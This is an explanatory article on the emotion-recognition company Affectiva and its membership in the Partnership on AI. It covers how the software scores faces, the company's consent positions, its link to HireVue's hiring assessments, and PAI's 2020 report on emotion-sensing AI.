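# Affectiva in the Partnership on AI: its membership and its part in the ethics of emotion-sensing AI

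## What are Affectiva and the Partnership on AI, and how did one join the other?

Affectiva is a Boston software company that analyses facial and vocal expressions of emotion. It grew out of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2009, and Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of eye-tracking systems, has owned it since 2021. The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit that large technology companies announced in 2016 to develop good practice in artificial intelligence with academic and civil society groups. Affectiva became a Partner, PAI's word for a member organisation, in October 2017, before PAI had opened any working groups.

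### Affectiva's origins, markets and sale

Rana el Kaliouby and Rosalind Picard founded Affectiva while they were colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. Their field is affective computing, the study of computing that senses, interprets, influences or simulates emotion and related states. Smithsonian Magazine described its aim as closing a communication gap between people and machines by adding the language of smiles, smirks and raised eyebrows. El Kaliouby came to the subject through autism, which interested her as a doctoral student at Cambridge and then as a researcher at MIT. By her account, the Media Lab was receiving so many requests for commercial applications by 2009 that she set up a company to meet them. *The Emotional Face of Machine Learning* (Klein, 2017), published five months before Affectiva joined PAI, reported that account and said the company had 30 staff and $25 million in funding.

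Affectiva sold its technology under the name Emotion AI. Its best-established use was in advertising research, where brands such as Kellogg's wanted something more data-driven than focus groups and surveys. The software could score viewers' faces while they watched a commercial. El Kaliouby (2017), in *Computers can now read your emotions*, counted more than 1,400 brands among the users. Other firms could build the analysis into their own products with a software kit. The thriller game Nevermind, for example, used it to become harder as the player showed signs of distress. Car companies wanted to track drivers' mood and attention. Affectiva later said that as a startup it had focused on the media analytics and automotive markets, and that it had raised a total of $53 million from investors. Nearly all the figures on its reach come from the company itself.

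Smart Eye (2021) announced on 25 May 2021 that it would buy Affectiva for $73.5 million. Korosec reported in *Emotion-detection software startup Affectiva acquired for $73.5M* that the deal was in cash and stock. Smart Eye already supplied carmakers with systems that monitor the driver's eyes, and wanted to extend them to everyone in the cabin. It completed the purchase later that year (Smart Eye, 2021). In December 2025, Smart Eye (2025) still named Affectiva as part of its business, along with iMotions, which it had also bought in 2021.

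### How the software reads a face

In el Kaliouby's outline, the software finds a face in a webcam image, marks points on it such as the corners of the mouth, classifies the expressions around those points and then translates combinations of expressions into emotions. Most of the later argument is about this last step.

*AFFDEX 2.0* (Bishay, Preston and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company's engineers built the detector for the second generation of its toolkit. They started with about 55,000 videos of people in more than 90 countries watching commercials. Human coders trained in the Facial Action Coding System, which assigns numbers to visible muscle movements, marked the movements they saw. For example, 4 is a furrowed brow, 12 is the raised lip corners of a smile, 15 is lip corners pulled down, and 24 is lips pressed together. The engineers then trained neural networks on 40,900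 of the videos to match the coders' marks, keeping 5,900 for tuning and 8,200 for testing.

So far nobody has labelled anything as anger. It comes in through a formula, a weighted sum of the scores for single movements, which in simplified form looks like this:

anger = a × (brow furrow) + b × (lip corners down) + c × (lips pressed) − d × (brow raise) − e × (smile)

The positive weights follow a table of the movements that go with each emotion, which Smart Eye's *Emotion AI 101* credits to the psychologists Friesen and Ekman. The engineers added the negative weights to reduce false alarms. For example, a smile or a raised brow counts against anger.

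If a viewer leans forward to read the small print in a commercial, with brow drawn and lips tight, the anger score goes up, although the viewer may only be concentrating. The coders recorded facial movements, and the formula linked those movements to emotions by convention. Neither step used what the people in the videos said they felt. The output is therefore perceived emotion, which an observer would attribute to a person, and it may differ from what the person feels.

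Affectiva's advertising did not always distinguish what people feel from what observers see in their faces. Gratch, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, used the company as his example in *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*. He noted that Affectiva offered to tell clients "how your customers and viewers feel", while its documentation explained that the algorithm mimics what outside observers would say the face is showing. Those observers, like the software, know nothing of the situation. In earlier work, Affectiva's coders had labelled some emotions directly, marking images for the presence or absence of disgust, but that too is an observer's judgement. The founders knew this difficulty from their own research. *When Human Coders (and Machines) Disagree on the Meaning of Facial Affect*, by Hoque, el Kaliouby and Picard, describes how hard it is to get true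 emotional labels for spontaneous video.

Bishay and colleagues scored each detector on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of faces with a given movement from faces without it. The 2016 version of the toolkit, the one nearest to what Affectiva was selling when it joined PAI, averaged 0.84, and its successor averaged 0.88. The older version scored about 0.83 for people labelled Caucasian, 0.77 for those labelled African and 0.65 for people over 65. The newer one nearly closed the gap between the first two groups but scored only 0.71 for people over 65. These scores measure agreement with the coders, so even a perfect score would not show what anyone felt.

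The amount of labelled data made a large difference to performance. In *Choose Settings Carefully*, Bishay, Ghoneim and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on a fifth of the training videos, and it got 67.1 per cent of its answers right. Trained on all of them, it got 76.3 per cent right. The labelling took a great deal of human work, much of it done by crowdworkers in Cairo, according to *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion*. The labelled set was still much smaller than the database of 6 million faces that Affectiva advertised in 2017.

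The scores still have some use. Gratch cites a study, supported by Affectiva, in which facial reactions to commercials predicted whether people liked them and, less accurately, whether they meant to buy the product. The predictions were best when the model also had the product category and the country. But only 17 per cent of the video frames showed any expression, so researchers could use the method to learn something about a panel of viewers but very little about one person. In *Facial Expression Analysis*, Affectiva replied that its critics' objections did not apply to its technology as market researchers used it, and pointed to its use by 70 per cent of the world's largest advertisers. Wide use shows that clients found the scores worth paying for, but it is not evidence that the scores match what people feel.

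Facial recognition is different from facial expression analysis, though people often confuse the two, and Klein's otherwise friendly profile described Affectiva's product as "mostly based on facial recognition techniques". iMotions' *Facial Recognition vs. Facial Expression Analysis* makes the same distinction as most of the industry. Recognition compares a face with stored records to identify someone, while expression analysis interprets facial movements without needing to know whose face it is. A rule against one may therefore not apply to the other.

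### The Partnership on AI in 2017 and 2018

The founders of the Partnership on AI (PAI) were Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Apple joined in January 2017, which is why PAI's own publications differ on the number of founding companies. *Progress Through Partnership* gives five, and *About Us* gives six. Six board members from outside the technology companies joined with Apple. Their institutions included the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation and OpenAI, which PAI counted as a nonprofit, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Google and DeepMind shared a seat, so the board had six directors from companies and six from elsewhere. PAI's bylaws require that balance, according to its *Transparency and Governance*.

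The fullest account of the organisation at this stage is the one its first executive director gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2018. Lyons (2018), in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, set out four goals:

- to develop and share best practices in the research, testing and use of AI
- to provide an open platform for discussion
- to advance public understanding
- to encourage ambitious projects for the public good

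She also told the committee that PAI "is not a lobbying organization". It aimed to be a resource for policymakers, mainly through research on best practices and the consequences of AI systems. A company that wanted a law passed or stopped would have to lobby elsewhere, but through PAI it could hope to influence the advice that officials read.

PAI planned to do most of its work on best practice in working groups. Partners chose which groups to join, and one for-profit and one nonprofit Partner co-chaired each. In *The Partnership on AI*, Heer (2018), who took part as a representative of the Association for Computing Machinery, traced the first three groups to a meeting in Berlin in October 2017 and later surveys of the members. They covered labour and the economy; AI in safety-critical settings such as healthcare and transport; and fair, transparent and accountable AI. PAI reported that the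 groups launched in New York, London and San Francisco in April and May 2018. By August they involved more than 150 people.

None of the working groups focused on emotion recognition. The one on fairness came closest, since its charter, as Heer summarised it, covered risks to equality, due process, civil liberties and human rights. Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters* lists the six co-chairs, none of whom came from Affectiva. They came from Microsoft, DeepMind, McKinsey, Princeton, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Centre for Internet and Society in India.

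### What a Partner took on

Under the rules that PAI publishes now, an organisation applies, the board approves or refuses, and a for-profit Partner then makes a yearly charitable contribution. The page with these rules dates from after Affectiva's admission, though the older *About Us* page also mentions dues from for-profit members. The two announcements of the admission do not give the sum that Affectiva paid or describe the board's decision.

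The contribution bought no control over PAI. PAI treats core corporate money as general support that donors cannot tie to a programme, and Lyons told Congress that Partners would contribute to its decisions "but never individually dictate" them. A startup also had no obvious route to the board. About five years after its founding, PAI announced in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* that company seats would no longer be limited to the founding firms, which implies that they had been until then.

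In return, a Partner subscribed to eight tenets, several of which bear on a business that films faces. Members were to work to protect "the privacy and security of individuals" and to respect the interests of everyone AI might affect. They held that people should be able to understand how AI systems operate, and they opposed technologies that would violate international conventions or human rights. That last commitment is the firmest, but the tenets include no procedure for deciding which technologies it covers. Most of the others are promises of effort, with verbs such as "seek", "strive" and "work to".

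Nothing in the tenets or the rest of Lyons's testimony provides for audits, complaints or expulsion. On the public evidence, membership placed very few enforceable obligations on Affectiva, and the company could keep selling the same products as before.

Peer pressure might have influenced the member companies where rules did not. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) had already raised the question of how much sway the nonprofits would have when good practice conflicted with the companies' business interests. Access Now, a digital rights nonprofit, resigned in 2020 after about a year as a member and wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Some disappointment was likely, since Access Now wanted outright bans on some biometric technologies and PAI was never likely to endorse them, but its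 remark about the companies is still a first-hand account from a former member.

### The admission of October 2017

In a post on 17 October 2017, the Partnership on AI announced Lyons's appointment and welcomed 21 new Partners to the existing 32. Seventeen of the new Partners were nonprofit or academic bodies. The other four were Affectiva, the consulting firm Accenture, the Canadian AI company Element AI and the chip designer NVIDIA. The partnership now had 19 companies and 34 other organisations. Affectiva was the emotion-recognition specialist among the Partners, though Amazon, Microsoft and IBM also designed systems for detecting emotion.

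The AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social effects of AI, joined PAI on the same day as Affectiva, as did two human rights organisations, Article 19 and Amnesty International. AI Now and Article 19 later campaigned against emotion recognition.

PAI's post gives no reason for choosing any of the four companies. The reason on record comes from Affectiva's own announcement two days later, which also carried el Kaliouby's case for consent and ethical design. Eric Horvitz, a director at Microsoft Research who chaired PAI's board, said in the announcement that the founders had wanted from the start to include "startups that are truly innovating and moving the AI industry forward". He praised the team's work on emotional intelligence in AI systems and mentioned his discussions with el Kaliouby, so the two had been in contact before the admission. His statement was a welcome written for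 a press release rather than an account of the board's reasoning, but it does show that he wanted small companies in PAI and was glad to include Affectiva.

Affectiva was an early startup member of Partnership on AI, but not the first. In May 2017 Partnership on AI had announced eight new for-profit Partners, seven of them established companies and the eighth Cogitai, which it described as a "start-up". Affectiva joined five months later, the week before the Berlin meeting and half a year before the first working group opened. It is less clear how long it stayed. A later, undated list of members from Partnership on AI does not include Affectiva, but it also omits Google and Facebook, so the absence is only weak evidence that Affectiva had left.

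## What did Affectiva argue for, and how did it use the membership?

By the time Affectiva announced its membership in October 2017, it had worked out most of the ethical position its executives defended over the next six years. They wanted people to opt in before software analysed their faces, and to get something worthwhile in return. They called for varied training data and teams, turned down security and lie-detection work, and accepted some regulation alongside standards set by the industry.

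### The company's position

Affectiva's most developed position was on consent. In the 2017 announcement, el Kaliouby, then its chief executive, called emotion data "perhaps the most personal information a person can provide" and said the company advocated opt-in consent. By 2020 she regarded consent from everyone the software analysed as non-negotiable, according to Hackford (2020) in *Reading Your Face*. In *AI in 2020* (2020), Affectiva rejected click-through agreements with dozens of pages of legal jargon as a form of consent, and said people have a right to know what a system collects, what for, and where the data are stored.

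Affectiva wanted its competitors to make emotion tracking opt-in, as it did. MIT Technology Review's *When our devices can read our emotions* (2019), an interview with Affectiva's marketing and product chief Gabi Zijderveld, describes the company as lobbying for industry-wide standards to that effect.

The promise of value in return was much vaguer. In 2017 el Kaliouby spoke of "providing consumers with value that compels them to share this data", where by "compels" she presumably meant "persuades". In its statements, Affectiva did not explain who would judge whether the benefit was large enough. In advertising research the benefit is clear, because research firms recruit and pay the viewers as panellists. A driver might get a warning before falling asleep, but it is harder to say what a job applicant gets.

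When el Kaliouby discussed bias, she usually started with the people who write the software. Moore (2018) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Empathy and Regulation* that el Kaliouby told a conference that a team without diversity would not think about how its system works on a woman wearing a hijab. Hendrick (2020), in *How to Humanize Technology and Mitigate Bias in AI*, recorded an example el Kaliouby gave two years later from Affectiva's own business. A luxury carmaker had sent a test set made up entirely of blond, blue-eyed people, and Affectiva sent it back with a reminder that the carmaker's drivers did not all look like that. El Kaliouby also said that Affectiva tied staff bonuses to programmes for reducing bias.

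Her account is the only evidence for those two stories, but the smaller racial gap in the newer detector's accuracy gives this commitment some measured support. Varied data still cannot settle the dispute over what the scores mean, because a detector could be equally wrong about anger in every group.

Affectiva refused some work because of its rule on consent. El Kaliouby told the Associated Press that the company had shunned "any security, airport, even lie detection stuff" (O'Brien, 2018, *How much all-seeing AI surveillance is too much?*). Zijderveld said this was because people under surveillance have no chance to opt in. She added that Affectiva had become a lot stricter about licensing than it had been "maybe even a few years ago".

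Affectiva was least specific about regulation. The speakers on el Kaliouby's 2018 panel agreed that laws were necessary, but she stressed mandatory ethics training for computer science and engineering students, which would cost companies nothing. Zijderveld agreed with her interviewer that the authorities in Washington were ineffectual, "because they don't understand it". In 2023 el Kaliouby was still asking for "thoughtful regulation" to protect privacy and reduce bias, but she did not propose a particular law.

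### The membership in public statements

In the 2017 announcement, Affectiva presented membership as a sign of status and a chance to learn. The subheading named the startup alongside PAI's founding companies. Affectiva said it would bring experience from its work with client brands, and that what it learned at PAI would help it shape its technology and avoid algorithmic bias.

By 2019 El Kaliouby was making a larger claim, presenting Affectiva's membership as evidence that somebody was dealing with the problem. In *How do we build trust between humans and AI?*, an article for the World Economic Forum, she wrote that some of the brightest minds in technology and academia were "already partnering up to set standards" for ethical AI. Her examples were an initiative at MIT and Harvard, and PAI, which she described as a collaboration between large technology companies "and start-ups like Affectiva".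 The article ended with an invitation to register for Affectiva's own conference. That spring she also told RE-WORK, a conference organiser, that Affectiva belonged to PAI "to help outline standards for ethical AI".

The membership also served as a credential. In a 2019 speaker biography for The New York Times, el Kaliouby appears as a member of PAI "alongside founding companies Amazon, Apple, Google's DeepMind and others".

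In April 2020 she cited the membership in an argument about who should govern AI. In October 2023, AI Magazine's *Lifetime of Achievement* quoted her as saying that she was part of PAI and the World Economic Forum "to help establish best practices, compliance and regulation". That went beyond what PAI said of itself, since its director had told Congress that it did not lobby. She also spoke of her own membership in the present tense two years after Smart Eye bought Affectiva, which is odd because PAI admits organisations rather than individuals. Either Affectiva was still a Partner or the quote was an old line from her biography.

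The four main statements are a press release, an opinion article, an essay promoting a book and a magazine profile. None of them mentions a working group that Affectiva joined, a document it helped to write or a decision it changed because of PAI. Such sources would not usually include these details, so the omission proves little, but they also do not show that membership changed anything at the company.

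### The argument that industry should lead

The essay of April 2020 comes closest to a full justification. El Kaliouby, in *Building Ethical, Empathic, and Inclusive AI*, wrote it to accompany her memoir, and its reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. Companies and governments are already abusing personal data.
2. Some regulation is therefore required.
3. The issues are complex, and the technology moves quickly.
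4. So the industry itself has to take a proactive role, with a strategy that neither inhibits progress nor sacrifices privacy.
5. This is one reason why Affectiva belongs to PAI.

The first step is sound. She cited no sources for it, but O'Brien had also reported her main example, China's use of AI to spy on ethnic minorities. She asserted the second step without arguing for it, though few of her critics would disagree. The third is plausible, and Zijderveld had illustrated it the year before with the senators who had to ask Facebook's leaders how the company made money.

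The fourth step is the weak one. If a subject is complex and changes quickly, rule-makers need expert help and should revise their rules often, but that doesn't mean the companies facing the rules should take the lead, because a regulator could hire its own engineers. She had to assume that companies would restrain themselves when restraint was expensive, yet she wrote in the same essay that technology companies have "a long history of acting first and asking for forgiveness later".

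The fifth step depends on what kind of body PAI was. She called it a tech industry consortium, but that description understates her case, because she also named the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, among its more than eighty members. Standards from such a group would not come from the industry alone. But PAI had no public procedure for auditing or expelling members. A few lines later she wanted governments, among others, to penalise companies that fall below basic human standards, so her argument for industry leadership relied on the state for enforcement.

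An obvious objection is that all this suited Affectiva. The company made its money from emotion-sensing technology, and rules that allowed any use with consent would have protected its main markets. El Kaliouby wrote that big technology companies were starting to see that governments would act if the companies didn't, which makes voluntary standards look like a way to hold off regulation.

In Affectiva's defense, a company that asks permission and turns customers away loses business to companies that do neither, so it has good reason to want one rule for everybody. Its self-interest would then match the public interest. This argument is stronger for opt-in consent, where Affectiva was asking for a limit on its own business, than for which uses should be allowed at all, because the uses the company ruled out did not include advertising or cars.

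### The Emotion AI Summit of October 2019

Affectiva ran a yearly conference, the Emotion AI Summit, which el Kaliouby described in the 2020 essay as another part of the same effort. She wanted it to bring together ethicists, academics and companies. The third summit took place in Boston on 15 October 2019, and PAI's executive director, Terah Lyons, sat on the ethics panel. Affectiva also announced Heather Patterson of Intel Labs and Deena Shakir of the investment firm Lux Capital as panellists, with Will Knight of WIRED as moderator.

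The programme in Affectiva's *Emotion AI Summit 2019* suggests a trade event with an ethics session. One of the five panels was on ethics, and two others were on road safety and the future of transport. Speakers included representatives of Hyundai, BMW and Mitsubishi Electric, from the industry where Affectiva was looking for customers.

Five days before the event, the company published an interview with Lyons, *Emotion AI Summit 2019 Spotlight* (2019). She spoke about AI in general and did not mention emotion recognition or Affectiva's products. She expected AI to make more decisions for people, which "could either be a good thing, or it could be very bad", and hoped developers would come to treat ethics as a routine part of building a product. Her examples of promising uses were healthcare and research on protein folding. She also appeared with five other speakers on the company's podcast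 about the summit. Her attendance was consistent with open discussion, one of PAI's stated goals. It also shows that a small member could get PAI's director to speak at its event.

### Refused money and consent in advertising tests

The best-known evidence of Affectiva's restraint is an investment it turned down. According to O'Brien, a CIA-backed venture capital fund took an interest in the technology, and el Kaliouby and her colleagues "did some soul-searching" before refusing. "We're not interested in applications where you're spying on people," she said. O'Brien did not name the fund or give the sum, so we can't tell how much money Affectiva gave up. He also did not date the refusal, which may have come before Affectiva joined PAI. The story fits with other accounts. Smithsonian Magazine reported that el Kaliouby had resisted using the software to watch airport crowds, pick out shoplifters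 or detect lies, and Zijderveld said that Affectiva had turned down surveillance business.

Other startups set different limits, so Affectiva had a choice and took the more cautious side. O'Brien described Kairos, a facial recognition company in Miami that refused all sales to law enforcement, and Neurala, a Boston firm that was helping Motorola build police body cameras able to find a person in a crowd.

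*How Transparency and Consent Can Build Trust in AI* (Pang, 2022), a post on Affectiva's blog, describes how the company handles consent and recordings in its advertising tests. Before a study begins, each participant can choose to take part with the camera on, take the survey with the camera off, or leave. The camera cannot start without agreement. Clients see only combined results, never the videos, and participants anywhere in the world can have their recordings deleted. This is the company's own description, from a year after the sale to Smart Eye, but it is specific, and the second option matters a great deal because it lets people refuse the camera and still take the survey.

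Consent at the start of a study does not mean that people stay aware of being filmed. Zijderveld said that people "quite quickly forget there's a camera there", and that this makes their reactions useful to advertisers. The recordings were also used as training data, whereas the options Pang listed concern recording and analysis for the survey at hand.

### Video recruitment

Hiring is the hardest case for the company's position. In the 2020 essay, el Kaliouby listed recruitment tools among the benefits of emotion AI, saying they could "eliminate much of the unconscious bias that occurs in hiring". She was more guarded in *Girl Decoded with Rana el Kaliouby*, an interview from the same month (Dooley, 2020). She said Affectiva did not assess candidates itself but supplied its technology to "some companies" that did. Hiring was not a core market, she said, because it required expertise Affectiva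 did not have.

She also explained how such a system works. Candidates record answers to about five questions, such as how they handled a tough situation. A model scores what they say and how they express themselves, then ranks the videos for a human recruiter to watch.

HireVue, an American seller of video interviews, is the only customer in this field that can be identified. The two companies were probably working together about a year before Affectiva joined PAI, since Affectiva's *Watch This AI Platform Assess Trump's and Clinton's Emotional Intelligence* reports that HireVue used Affectiva's software on the 2016 presidential debates. That was a publicity exercise, but in October 2024 the journalist Hilke Schellmann said that HireVue had also used Affectiva for emotion recognition in hiring. She was speaking to el Kaliouby on *How AI is shaping the job market*, an episode of el Kaliouby's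 podcast Pioneers of AI. El Kaliouby did not dispute the claim. She defended the aim and said, "We did end up pausing our partnership with them."

She gave no date for the pause. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reports that HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced this the following January. Affectiva may have withdrawn on principle before March 2020, or their partnership may have lapsed because HireVue no longer needed the software. If HireVue was the main customer, el Kaliouby was promoting emotion AI in hiring a month after that customer had stopped using it.

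HireVue's spokesperson gave a different account, telling The Sociable for *Emotion analytics used in AI recruitment tools* (2020) that its assessments had "never 'read emotions'". The two accounts may be compatible, because HireVue could have used the software's scores for facial movements without converting them into emotions. A 2019 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Press Herald, partly supports this explanation. In it, HireVue's chief psychologist said that "Facial Action Units" could make up 29 per cent of a candidate's score. But the Post also reported that the system judged how excited someone seemed about a task, which is very close to reading an emotion.

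This use looks doubtful under Affectiva's principles on consent, because an applicant who refuses the camera may lose the job, far more than a paid panellist would lose by refusing. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about HireVue. EPIC's complaint, *In re HireVue*, objected that the company evaluated applicants with an "opaque, proprietary algorithm". A few months later, Affectiva was asking the industry for the opposite, clarity. HireVue said it had done nothing illegal, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). The European Union has since banned most emotion inference at work.

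The claim about bias is even weaker. El Kaliouby argued that human interviewers are biased, which is true, and that the algorithm is blind to gender, ethnicity and age. Yet she also told Dooley that more expressive candidates did better, because top performers had shown a wider range of expression, though she added that this depended on the job. Dooley had once tried the software himself and come out as "just about a flat line". In the same interview, El Kaliouby said that women in the United States smiled 40 per cent more than men, that there was no such difference in Britain, and that people in East Asia showed much less emotion than Egyptians. A system can ignore gender and still favour one sex if it rewards smiling. Affectiva compared people with others from their own country, which would correct for nationality but not for gender or temperament.

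Schellmann described this problem on the podcast. One large retailer found that applicants with a friend in the store stayed longer, but a check showed that selecting for this would have discriminated against African Americans. She agreed that people are poor judges of candidates, but said nobody had done the long-term studies needed to show whether software is better. Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) found that sellers of emotion AI for hiring nevertheless present its use as a moral imperative for employers.

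El Kaliouby's last safeguard was that the algorithm only moves good candidates to the top and does not reject anyone. But HireVue advertised that employers could use its system to cull weaker applicants quickly. Being ranked at the bottom of a long list may differ little from being rejected.

The available sources don't name the other recruitment firms that Affectiva supplied, or give the price, dates or conditions of its agreement with HireVue. Zijderveld said that Affectiva's licences contained safeguards against misuse. The sources don't show whether HireVue's licence required it to let applicants interview without facial analysis, as Affectiva let people watch commercials without it.

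## What did the Partnership do on emotion-sensing AI, and what was Affectiva's part?

PAI published one report devoted to emotion-sensing AI, Gretchen Greene's *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* (30 July 2020). Greene, a data protection and privacy lawyer who led PAI's project on the subject, surveyed the technology and drew up questions for discussing it, but set no rules. Affectiva was a Partner for at least part of the project, but the clearest link between the company and the report is a footnote citing the memoir of Affectiva's chief executive.

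### How Greene worked

Greene spent twelve months on the project in 2019 and 2020 and talked to more than 200 people, including engineers, company founders, psychologists, journalists and civil liberties advocates. She led meetings in the United States and Britain, but the pandemic prevented the meetings she had planned in Hong Kong and Brazil. All the conversations were in English, which is a weakness because one of her questions is how the display of emotion differs between cultures.

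Part of the work took place among researchers. In September 2019 the field's ACII conference held its first panel on the misuse of affective computing, with Greene, Gratch, Picard and two others. In Blueskeye's *Ethics in Affective Computing*, one researcher recalls a dinner with Greene and Gratch where they discussed data protection law, health privacy law and whether papers should cite approval from an ethics board. Greene's contacts included a co-founder of Affectiva and a scientist who had criticised its advertising.

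The people at Greene's meetings came from such different backgrounds that they had no shared understanding of how companies were already using the technology. This made it hard for them to discuss how anyone should use it, so Greene wrote the report to give them that understanding.

### The survey of data and uses

Greene listed seven kinds of human behaviour that software can draw on: face, voice, posture, bodily signals such as heart rate, location, choice of words, and the way someone uses a device, including how hard they press the keys. She then described applications in twelve fields. A billboard in London's Piccadilly Circus showed advertisements based on the apparent age, gender and mood of passers-by. McDonald's restaurants in Japan checked whether staff smiled at customers, and farmers used facial analysis to spot pain in sheep. She intended no judgement by including a use or leaving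 it out.

Two of her examples involve customers of Affectiva, though she did not name Affectiva itself. One is Nevermind, the game that gets harder as the player shows stress. The other is HireVue, which she described as using facial expressions to capture the moods of job candidates. By then HireVue had stopped using facial analysis but had not yet announced this.

Most of the signals in the survey do not come from a face, so a law that covered only cameras would leave out wearables, call-centre software and programs that search staff emails for signs of fatigue.

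### One term, several meanings

Greene's most useful finding was that people used "emotion recognition", "affect recognition" and "emotion AI" to mean different things, often without noticing. Her example was the AI Now Institute's 2019 report. On one page, it defined affect recognition as a subclass of facial recognition claimed to detect personality and mental health as well as emotion. On another, it defined the term as a way of detecting emotional states from facial expressions, tone of voice or gait.

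With photographs of faces, "emotion recognition" could mean any of three things:

- detecting a smile
- predicting which emotion an observer would see in the face
- predicting what the person actually felt

Someone who calls emotion recognition impossible may mean the last of these, while a company that calls it routine may mean the first. Training labels for photographs almost always come from hired workers who choose from a short list of emotions. Researchers who use heart rate and similar data often have the people they monitor fill in mood questionnaires, so their models at least learn from what people said they felt.

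The confusion also affects evidence about public opinion. Greene cited a Pew survey in which 54 per cent of Americans objected to advertisers using facial recognition to see how people respond to public displays. She could not tell whether these people disliked the analysis of their reactions or thought that the advertiser would identify them.

Greene thought loose terms make criticism seem broader than it is and tie emotion analysis too closely to face recognition. This view would suit Affectiva, which wanted the two kept apart. But loose terms can also help sellers, and Greene warned that some products may do less than their sellers claim. Affectiva's offer to tell clients how their customers "feel" is open to that objection. Greene largely avoided all three terms, including the one Affectiva used as its trade name, and found it very difficult to get agreement on replacements.

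### The questions

The core of the report is a list of about 40 questions in seven groups.

| Group | An example of what Greene asks |
|---|---|
| Thinking big | Are there uses that society should avoid completely? |
| Existing frameworks | Does affective computing need different safeguards from other AI? |
| Human and machine | How far should human ability decide what is acceptable for AI? |
| Accuracy and inclusivity | May a new company build a product that works for only some people? |
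| Privacy and other rights | Who has access to the inferences? |
| Autonomy and best interest | When could it harm people to tell them what software infers about their emotions? |
| Transparency and communication | How should people explain the difference between perceived and felt emotion? |

Several of Greene's questions bear directly on Affectiva's business, such as whether a use affects access to jobs. She asks how much control people should have over when software infers their emotions, but none of her questions mentions opt-in consent, the company's main demand. If Affectiva urged its consent rule on her, the list barely reflects it.

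Greene illustrated the questions by applying the one about access to software that detects depression. If only the user sees the result, it may lead to treatment, give them a name for what they have been feeling, or help them notice habits that worsen their depression. If others see it, the user's reputation and income may suffer. Although well-known musicians and athletes have talked openly about their depression, Greene thought the risk remained for everyone else. She concluded that detection will often be against people's interests unless they control who can see the result.

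The US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies only to health plans, certain care providers, health data clearinghouses and their business associates. It could protect an inference of depression made in a clinic, but Greene judged that it would almost certainly not apply if a music service, an online game, a fitness watch or interview software picked up depression from the way someone speaks or behaves.

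The example assumes that the detection works, so better accuracy would not remove the problem. An employer who saw a mistaken result could do just as much harm. The example also points to a gap in consent as Affectiva described it. That consent covered collecting and storing data, but the danger here depends on who sees the conclusion. Greene did not propose a remedy, such as extending HIPAA or banning such inferences outside medicine.

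She also thought the technology might ease two widespread problems, loneliness and tired or distracted driving. She considered automated influence more worrying than automated detection, because emotion drives what people do. Most products in use at the time did simpler things, such as detecting a smile or checking that a driver's eyes were on the road.

### Why there were no rules

The people Greene consulted did not agree on the answers, or even on whether these were the right questions. She also stated that the views in the report were hers alone, not PAI's. The report therefore set no requirements for Affectiva or the other Partners.

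PAI was firmer about the software that American courts use to assess defendants. Its report, described in Partnership on AI's *Research, Publications & Initiatives*, concluded that the tools were not ready for decisions to imprison people, and set out ten requirements for jurisdictions to weigh before using them. PAI posed questions about emotion-sensing AI instead, partly because Greene's contacts did not agree. Commercial interest may be another reason. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all helped found PAI, and Greene noted that they offered emotion labelling in their cloud services or had done so. There is no evidence that any of them blocked a stronger text.

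PAI gave the report little prominence afterwards. It is missing from the same undated list of publications and from the review of the year's work in PAI's 2020 annual report. PAI's closest current programme is about chatbots. According to PAI's *AI & Human Connection*, PAI is writing guidance on how chatbots should respond to people in a mental health crisis, with a final version due in 2027. The programme's account of its history goes back to work on synthetic media in 2018 and on human–AI interaction in 2019, but does not include Greene's project.

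### Traces of Affectiva

Greene asked whether more diverse teams and outside partners might make software more accurate for particular groups. In a supporting footnote, she cited el Kaliouby's memoir, *Girl Decoded*, which describes how a team labelling data in Cairo noticed that a set of faces included no women wearing a hijab. Affectiva then added some.

The story supports el Kaliouby's case for diverse teams, but it is a single anecdote from the head of the company, and Greene gave no figures for how the detector performed on women in hijabs before or after. The footnote also doesn't show that Affectiva took part in the project, since Greene could have found the story in the published book without speaking to anyone at the company.

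The acknowledgements name twelve contributors: four from Microsoft Research, three from the Hastings Center, two from the BBC, and one each from the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, the Future of Privacy Forum and the MIT Media Lab. The Media Lab contributor was Picard, whom Greene listed as an MIT researcher. Nobody is listed as representing Affectiva, and Picard's help is no evidence that the company contributed, because the Media Lab was itself a Partner.

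But Greene also thanked people she did not name, and the 200 or more people she consulted included startup founders and staff. It would be surprising if she had never spoken to Affectiva, the emotion-recognition specialist among PAI's members, but the acknowledgements don't show whether she did.

Other PAI work offers no firmer evidence of Affectiva's involvement. About 70 people joined the working group on fairness in 2018, according to Partnership on AI's *“Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI” Working Group launches in London*, which names only the two co-chairs. A group on collaboration between people and AI systems, which first met that November, was closer to Affectiva's field. PAI did not name the group's roughly 30 members in *PAI Research Promotes Responsible Collaborations between People and AI Systems*.

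That group helped produce Partnership on AI's *Human-AI Collaboration Framework and Case Studies* (2019), a set of 36 questions for people who design or study such systems. They include whether the goals are emotional, whether the interaction depends on empathy, and whether the person needs to consent. Like Greene's list, the framework does not prescribe answers. Seven case studies accompany it, each with a named author, none of whom came from Affectiva. Samsung employees wrote the two that were close to Affectiva's concerns, one on mental health chatbots and one on passengers in self-driving cars.

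In September 2019 more than 200 people attended PAI's yearly meeting in London. PAI's account of the meeting, *Co-Creating the Future of Responsible AI*, describes a working session on facial recognition and a conversation about sensors in public places, but no session on emotion recognition and no speaker from Affectiva. It does not list the audience. A few weeks later PAI's director appeared on stage at Affectiva's own summit, so the two organisations were in touch.

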